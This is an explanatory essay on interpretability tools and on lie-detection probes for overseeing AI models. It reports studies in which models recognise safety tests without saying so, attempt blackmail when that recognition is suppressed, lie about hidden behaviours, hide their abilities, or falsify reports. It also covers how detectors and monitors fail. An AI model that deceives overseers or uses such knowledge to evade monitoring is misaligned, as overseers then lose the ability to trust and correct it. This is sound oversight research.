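A truth probe scores only the claims that researchers think to test. Other tools turn an activation into words, which can form a statement or just a list of concepts, such as "dog, man, biting", that can't be true or false. The table gives invented examples of how four of these tools might describe the activation at the end of "The dog did not bite the man".

| Tool | Possible output |
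|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | dogs; biting; negation |
| Activation oracle, asked "Did the dog bite the man?" | No |
| Natural language autoencoder | A sentence denies that a dog bit a man, and an explanation probably follows |
| Jacobian lens | dog, bite, not, safe |

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a weighted sum of a few of its units, called features. The sum here might be 4 × "dogs" + 3 × "biting" + 2 × "negation". The network is trained to rebuild the activation accurately from as few features as possible. The features have no names, so a person or a language model has to infer what each one stands for from the texts that activate it most strongly.

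A list of active features doesn't show how the features are related. A "negation" feature would be active for "The dog that had not eaten bit the man", even though the dog did bite. There are also too many propositions for each to have its own feature. A thousand nouns and a hundred verbs make 100 million sentences like "The dog bit the man", about three times the number of units in Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet.

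### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the model they wanted to study. A prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark holds a place for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program takes the vector **h** at that place and adds the activation **v**, rescaled to the same length:

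$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+|\mathbf{h}|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|}$$

The oracle's later layers then process the activation together with the question. In training, the oracles answered questions about a chatbot's instructions and yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?". They also predicted the tokens just before or after those whose activations they received.

The researchers tested the oracle on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help users guess a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle had not received activations from these versions before the test, and the prompts didn't contain the word. It produced the correct word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

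*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from the text. This is unlikely to explain how an oracle names a word that the text doesn't contain, but it could explain many correct answers about ordinary text. It is a particular problem for questions about truth, because the oracle is a copy of the model and contains most of the same factual knowledge. The oracle could reconstruct "Paris is in France", evaluate the statement and answer "yes", even if the original model had not evaluated it.

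An oracle's "yes" expresses a proposition, but the question supplies much of the content. Questions can also be leading. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, its output was a made-up explanation about a memorable brand name.

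### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

The main method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic doesn't need a question. A *natural language autoencoder* works like a game in which one player describes a picture and another redraws it from the description alone:

1. The model under study processes a text, and the researchers record its activation **h** at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
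2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model, receives **h** in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, reads only *z* and produces a vector **ĥ**.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring **ĥ** closer to **h**.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation **h̄**:

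$$L=\mathbb{E}\,|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}|^2,\qquad \text{variance explained}=1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}|^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the explanations account for 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs separate words, which can't change gradually as its weights change. For open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

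A fresh copy of the model had never received an activation as an input token, and its explanations were nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start". They gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts that stopped at random points and asked it to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After this training, the reconstructions usually explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

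The warm start strongly shaped the finished explanations, which still have the summaries' style of short paragraphs under topic headings. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled even as the reconstructions improved, so the training objective doesn't require English sentences. A verbalizer that started with keyword lists might have kept writing them. The fact that the explanations contain statements is therefore not evidence that the activations encode propositions. The later training did add information, since it roughly doubled the variance explained and improved the explanations on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

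An explanation can also score 0.7 despite serious mistakes. Suppose that half the texts contain a "not", and that the "not" accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations. Leaving open whether the dog bit the man would lower the score by 0.01, and getting it wrong would lower it by 0.04. Training rewards the verbalizer much more for getting the general subject right.

### Editing the explanations

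The two copies could have developed a private code in which, for example, the choice of synonyms carried information. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes lowered the variance explained only slightly. Shortening an explanation to two or three sentences, which removes content, lowered it much more. The reconstructor therefore depends mainly on what the explanations mean.

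This invariance is in the explanations, and the model's own activations could still differ a great deal between "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog". A list of topics would also keep its content when translated into French, so a better test of structure would be to swap the dog and the man in an explanation and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used edited explanations to change a model's behaviour. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two vectors, and added a scaled version of it to the model's activation.

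In one experiment, the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The explanations of its activations described even numbers as rewarded, so the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized". Adding the resulting vector at a single token made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector.

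The edit changed only what the explanation claimed about the reward, so it didn't simply promote a word that the model then repeated. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can capture content that the model uses. But a general shift from "good" to "bad" might have had the same effect. The researchers could rule this out by making something else in the explanation sound bad and checking that the model still chose even numbers. The model's preference for even numbers also changed with small details of the prompt, and it didn't appear in the public version of the model.

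Another experiment used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and that Opus normally ends with "rabbit". The explanations already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. One ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Because the new words were in the edited explanation, the result shows that the model had planned a rhyme, but not that it had represented a statement about a rabbit.

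### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The explanations can also show whether a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle was going to shut it down and was having an affair. Opus did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

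To measure this, the researchers produced explanations for 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model found at least one explanation that identified the situation as a test. More than 5% of responses counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate for real coding sessions at Anthropic was 4% (2 of 50).

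Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether they changed when they should. Rewriting the tests to look more like real use lowered the figures or left them the same on all eleven evaluations tried, though several of the differences were within the noise. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised the figures on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered them. The vector result is weaker evidence because adding the vector puts the content directly into the activations that the verbalizer receives.

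Both coding sessions that the measure flagged were conversations about designing evaluations, and nobody was testing the model in either one. The explanations apparently reflected this topic, and the grading model treated that as the proposition "I am being tested". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their main difficulty in designing the grader was distinguishing explanations that identify a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject.

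The measure can also miss awareness of being tested when the model states it. In the blackmail test, Opus mentioned a test more often than the explanations did. Even tokens right next to these remarks had explanations that didn't mention a test. A judgement that affects a whole response may be readable at only a few tokens, so a single activation is an unreliable sample of what the model accepts.

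### Confabulation

Some explanations contain false claims about the text. One included the false claim that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors *confabulation*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the explanations and compare them with the texts. Claims about themes, such as that the text concerned the Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. Claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens.

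The missing details may not be in the activation in any usable form. Attention lets a model look back at an earlier name, so it doesn't need to copy the name into every later activation. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that two texts that differ only in a name must have different activations at the last token, but the difference can be very small. The verbalizer may also miss details that are there, or training may reward it too little for reporting them. The warm start may have added to the problem, because its prompt called for specific examples from the text, and the verbalizer could have learned to write names whether or not it could read them from the activation.

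In one experiment, deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. A wrong title may therefore help the reconstructor because it still indicates the right kind of document, but the trends in this experiment were noisy. A more direct test would be to train a probe to read the correct names from the same activations. If the probe succeeded on new texts, the errors would come from the verbalizer.

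The verbalizer might also add information from its own weights. The researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from documents about an invented Oxford study, that the programs used to score its answers in training had certain biases. Some explanations of its activations mentioned the study, even for unrelated prompts. But the verbalizer was a copy of the same model, so its own weights also contained information about the study. Verbalizers trained on a later layer did not mention the general idea that the scoring programs were biased, though they often mentioned particular biases. This suggests that the activations at least affected which information from its weights the verbalizer used.

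An explanation can make a false claim about the text and still describe the model correctly. The model could have wrongly guessed that the passage would cite the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", and an accurate explanation would report that guess. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, does not call implausible explanations false, for example when an explanation is about dogs but the text is a baking recipe. We therefore can't use the rate of errors about texts to estimate how often the explanations are wrong about what the model accepts or intends.

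### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* is less expressive than a verbalizer, but it doesn't require a second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed it to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. In this case the input is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, and the output is the final layer's activation at the same or a later position *t*′. The researchers average these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts:

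$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

The model's own matrix *W*ᵤ turns a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. "Norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. A direction might promote "spider" in one poem only because of the rhyme, so the lens uses averaging to find directions that promote the word across many contexts.

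The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, "8". But it ranks high in the lens at the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each token has its own direction, or *lens vector*, at each layer. The *J-space* consists of positively weighted sums of a small number of lens vectors, usually up to 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. A natural language autoencoder is meant to describe the whole activation, whereas the lens picks out a small part that the model can easily put into words.

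### Swapping and suppressing concepts

To test whether the model uses this part, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. The model then answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

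When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model's answers changed to China's capital, language and continent. In a larger test, swaps between countries almost always worked, but swaps between number words never did at normal strength. The model can therefore use a country in the J-space in many different inferences. But the country is only part of a proposition, and the prompt supplies the rest, such as "the capital of".

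The model doesn't use the J-space for some tasks. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named the franc as the country's currency before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So an intervention can change what a model reports without changing everything that depends on the same information.

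The researchers also suppressed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, this cut accuracy to almost zero on questions with an unstated middle step, but had almost no effect on judging sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

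In another blackmail test, the researchers suppressed only the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, though in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. The suppressed vectors evidently helped it recognize that the scenario wasn't real.

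### Words without relations

Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens outputs a list of separate concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. The researchers think the model may well combine concepts into relations and assign them roles in ways that the lens can't detect.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. The word "63" alone doesn't show whether the model will double the number or add 7 to it, but the model evidently distinguishes the two cases. In Opus 4.5 the intermediate results appear at successive layers, so a value's role may depend partly on the layer at which it appears.

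Sometimes several words in the lens express a single topic. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With a long list of related words, it showed nearly the whole category, including words the model hadn't reached yet. With a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared at once across all layers, and only one or two at any single layer.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) interpret such results as a small number of coherent ideas. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace", which in their theory makes a few contents at a time available to many brain processes. They note that the activity of the J-space's vectors is "spiky", as one would expect if a continuous system imitated separate symbols. They think the human workspace acquired something like a language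 of thought, with symbols and grammar.

This would partly support Fodor, though the symbols would be made of vectors, as Hinton wanted. In another experiment that fits this idea, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences about, for instance, where someone's sister wanted to go. In the early layers the activations reflected the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model they were usually close to those for one country or the other. However, clearly separate symbols don't have to form sentences. A shopping list has symbols but no grammar, and these results don't show that the J-space has a grammar.

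The lens can also show only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues tried to address this with an *oracle lens*, which describes an activation in short phrases. In one prompt, a user had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. The ordinary lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous", and a reader had to work out what was dangerous. The oracle lens produced "this dosage be toxic", which is ungrammatical but much closer to a proposition. However, its phrases explained only 31% of the variance in a rescaled version of the activations, and at most positions they read like predictions of the text to come. A phrase could therefore state something the model was likely to write, even if the model did not represent it as true.

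The same problem affects single words. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens. A separate probe, with its J-space part removed, hardly reacted, although it reacted strongly to real Python code. So "Python" could be present in the model's J-space while other parts of its activations still represented the code as JavaScript. In similar experiments, the lens also showed words such as "imagine" and "thinking". These words might mark an attitude, but the list doesn't show which content they apply to.

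Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with natural language autoencoders by giving each to an automated investigator, which judged 18 claims about what Opus represented in six conversations. The two tools did about equally well on four conversations, but the lens did worse on the even-number experiment (4.5 against 10.0 out of 10) and on one in which Opus answered an English message in Russian (6.0 against 9.9). The comparison favours the autoencoder because the researchers took the correct answers from its earlier results.

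Independent evidence supports the autoencoder's explanations in the Russian case. They described the user as a native Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka, while the lens showed no specifically Russian words that early. Opus still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

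## Whether people overseeing a model could read its beliefs

People who oversee a model want to know what it takes to be true, because its words may not tell them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, overseers have to audit a model before release, monitor it in use, and investigate when something goes wrong. Suppose that a coding agent has finished a job and reports "All the tests passed". An overseer might be worried about any of four things:

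- **A false belief.** Some tests failed, but the agent misread the results and takes its report to be true.
- **A lie.** The agent says that the tests passed while taking this to be false.
- **A deceptive intention.** The agent is trying to make the engineer believe something false. It could do this without lying, by running only the easy tests and truthfully reporting that they passed.
- **A risky topic.** The software is for breaking into other people's computers, and everything the agent says about it may be true.

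### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that controls a vault to protect a diamond. A *predictor* receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, so the predicted footage would look perfect.

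To predict that footage, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a *reporter*, a second output of the same network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers for training only when they are sure what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of those answers right. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage.

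| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training examples resemble the first two rows, so training on them does not favour the translator. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

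The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one attempt to separate the two reporters. It uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, so the proposal is to reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by making its answers depend on an irrelevant difference between the worlds, such as the voltage in a wire.

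Truth directions have the same weakness, because they may represent what is "commonly believed" instead of what is true. The two differ when the model has information that people lack, which is when overseers most need to read its beliefs.

The predictor may also have no single state for the proposition that the diamond is in the vault. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, it represents what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A reporter would have to calculate whether the person's proposition is true from many others, and a probe for a single direction could miss it.

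The questions about the vault concern the outside world, so an evaluator who learns that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without deciding whether the system lied. Most detectors that researchers have built since then are meant to find lies or deception instead.

### Detectors for lies and deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Cooney, who re-implemented the method, explains that the training data combined factual sentences with instructions either to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut the last five words off each sentence, so "The Atlantic Ocean lies between Europe and North America" would stop at "The Atlantic Ocean lies", before it was true or false. The honest and deceptive examples therefore differ mainly in the instruction, and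 the probe learns to recognise when a model is set to deceive rather than when a statement is false.

The probe's score for a response is the average of its token scores. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary chat responses, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the averages for whole responses. Correcting the error lowered the detection rate on a set of roleplaying scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

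*Liars' Bench*, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in the same year, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes four of its settings:

| Setting | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|
| Convincing game | On instruction, the model tries to convince a user that it is, for example, human, against its normal description of itself |
| Gender secret | A model that has learned to assume the user's gender denies knowing it |
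| Harm-pressure choice | In a harmful context, the model gives a different answer to a multiple-choice question from the one it normally gives |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | In a harmful context, the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous |

In the harm-pressure choice setting, the model makes a false claim about the outside world. In all the others, the claim is about what the model is or what it knows. There is no obvious reason why a probe that had learned to recognise false sentences about cities would react to "I don't know whether you are a man or a woman". Cooney reports that Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe and a method based on follow-up questions both did little better than guessing in many of the benchmark's settings. Researchers now use these settings to check whether a probe detects lying in general or only lies like those in its training data, as in *Audits Need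 Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). In July 2026, 19 teams spent a month trying to beat the best existing detectors on a leaderboard inspired by the benchmark (EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*).

Training on more kinds of lies may not be enough to make a lie detector work on new ones. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings in which models agreed with users' mistakes, hid their abilities or gave false reasons for their answers. They trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half the kinds of lies, and tested them on the other half. Training raised the AUROC, the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer, from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies (guessing gives 0.5). On new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely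 more than the same models achieved with a good prompt.

The detectors transferred best between similar lies. One trained on models that denied having an ability also worked on models that chose bad chess moves on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on roleplay. These detectors answer a question in words instead of using a probe, so poor transfer is not limited to linear probes. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without training for the task when the researchers asked it about the lies. But a model that was hiding something could also lie when asked.

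Cooney compared four lie detectors on two groups of models. The first group was 31 ordinary models instructed to answer trivia questions falsely when they knew the right answer. The second was 13 models that had learned a hidden behaviour from training and denied it when asked. For example, one treated every user as a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest.

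| Detector | What it uses | Instructed lies | Hidden behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | Activations at the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions on other subjects | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language-model judge | The written reasoning and the answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

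(The judge's range in the third column is for the two models from which the researchers made the 13.)

Goldowsky-Dill's method still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the hidden behaviours, so it usually scored a lie higher than an honest answer. Its threshold had been set on ordinary chat and was wrong for these conversations. The method did no better than chance when an ordinary model was only told to keep the user's gender secret, which suggests that it can't detect this kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 in that case, so its trouble with the hidden behaviours probably came from how those models were trained.

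Cooney distinguishes two uses for lie detectors. As one tool among many, a detector can help auditors even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. A safety argument may need much more, such as 95% confidence that a model does *not* believe it has a certain goal, which Cooney considers far out of reach. Such a claim depends on the detector finding nothing, which can happen for many reasons. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, point out that probing the wrong layer or token can make information look absent. For one of the models they tested on navigating a grid, probes predicted the next move 12 to 16 percentage points more accurately at well-chosen tokens than at random ones.

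### Probes in deployed systems

Google already uses probes to protect Gemini against misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The model already computes the activations that a probe reads, so running the probe takes very little extra computation. Their best probes classified the requests about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

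Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 are harmful and score 5, while the rest score −1. The average score is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that use the highest-scoring tokens, and others that average over windows of ten tokens and take the highest window. They also tried having a probe decide the clear cases and a language model decide the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. This combination made fewer mistakes than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. Attackers who kept adapting their prompts remained a problem.

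*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) is less positive about probes on their own. It says they are known to be less accurate than language-model classifiers, and lists this as one reason few systems use probes.

These probes detect risky topics. A person who asks for help with an attack hasn't said anything false, and Kramár and colleagues' probes examine only the request, before the model has answered. The same is true of the probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes' success shows that activations contain useful information about a text, which few people doubted, but it isn't evidence that anyone can read a model's beliefs.

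*AgentDecept* (2026) comes closer to testing for lies. It tested probes on records of Gemini working as an agent under pressure, and a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. But the activations came from replaying the records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The result can therefore show at most that GLM's activations distinguish deceptive records from honest ones, not what Gemini took to be true.

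### How many flagged answers are lies

A high AUROC can also give a misleading picture of how a detector would perform in use, because most answers are honest. Suppose that a model lies in one answer out of every 1,000, and that a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. Among 100,000 answers:

| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 90 |
| Honest answers | 99,900 | 999 |

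The share of flagged answers that are lies is

$$\frac{90}{90+999}\approx 8.3\%$$

so about eleven out of every twelve alarms are false. On a benchmark in which half the answers are lies, the same detector would flag 45,000 lies and 500 honest answers, and 98.9% of its alarms would be correct. Nothing about the detector has changed, only how common lies are.

The flags are still useful for deciding what to check, since a flagged answer is about 80 times as likely to be a lie as a random one. Suppose a language model then reviews the flagged answers and confirms the flag on 90% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers. That leaves 81 lies and about 50 honest answers, so 62% of the answers still flagged are lies. This assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both react to the same suspicious phrases, the second will remove fewer false alarms.

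A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms, but it can miss most of the lies. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold flagged 2% of Gemini's neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the task. If an honest agent takes 20 turns, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

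### Knowing which answers are lies

Every detection rate so far depends on someone knowing which answers were lies. People can check whether the tests passed, but they have no independent way to check whether the agent believed they did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that the same problem affects almost every test of deception. It also doubts that researchers can assume a model holds the beliefs they tried to implant.

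In one of its examples, taken from a benchmark, the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a breach. When the President asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini assured him that they were and described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction without trying to deceive anyone. One of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' scenarios is similarly ambiguous. In it, a model plays a trading bot that conceals its use of inside information.

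A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that when Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to convince otherwise. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, then "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. The convincing game in Liars' Bench depends on the assumption that the model's belief stays the same.

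A model can also give a false answer without trying to make anyone believe it. If it was trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may only have learned a response to the name. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door without needing to go out might be trying to fool its owner, or might have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit.

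The labels in existing lie-detection datasets are unreliable. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with more information, about 25% changed. Cooney had a language model check the harm-pressure answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and the checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the "lies" and 13% of the "honest" answers. A perfect lie detector would score badly on such data, and a detector that scored well might have learned the labeling errors.

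Researchers have partial substitutes for observing a belief. The most direct is to train a model to keep a secret and check whether the secret affects its other behaviour. Cooney's model that treats every user as a woman denies knowing the user's gender, but when asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine "contente". On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the better version of this kind of model acted on the secret 78% of the time, compared with 49% for the version in Liars' Bench that assumed the user was a man. Acting on the secret in an unrelated task is better evidence of a belief than a memorised denial.

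As with other implanted beliefs, though, researchers need a separate method to confirm that the model holds the belief, so their tests leave out beliefs that no method can yet detect. Cooney used the model's written reasoning as confirmation, and removed examples in which it didn't clearly show the belief. This favours the judge, which reads that reasoning, so its score of 0.82 is probably too high. Nobody knows how well any of the detectors would do on a belief that didn't appear in the text.

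Another substitute is to change something that ought to change the belief. In the coding example, researchers could replace the test results with ones in which every test passed. The agent's report would stay the same, word for word, but a lie detector should stop flagging it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure of whether a model recognises that it is being tested passed a check of this kind. It mostly fell when they made the tests look more realistic. Such a check rules out detectors that react only to the report, but not ones that react to the test results whether or not the agent accepted them.

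Researchers can also look for agreement between methods, such as a probe, the written reasoning and the model's actions. Agreement is good evidence only if the methods tend to fail for different reasons. Asking the model is a particularly weak check. When Cooney's team questioned Llama 3.3 70B before any special training, its answers included claims that it had a hidden objective and a goal that it was not meant to disclose. In another test, its answers contained confessions to four invented habits, such as fabricating citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, so a probe that agreed with those confessions would also have been wrong.

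### Reasoning that no longer appears in the text

The best detector in Cooney's comparison and the best evidence for the planted beliefs both depended on models writing down their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly solve difficult problems without showing how, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute concluded that other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace monitoring this reasoning.

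In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing it down improves closely in step with their pretraining. If so, developers can't easily make models more capable without also making them better at unwritten reasoning. A model could then work out, without writing it down, that three tests failed and still report that every test passed, and only its activations would show whether the report was a lie or a mistake.

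Developers' safety claims already depend partly on what models are privately inclined to do. In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. METR also said it wasn't confident its methods would have detected a higher risk.
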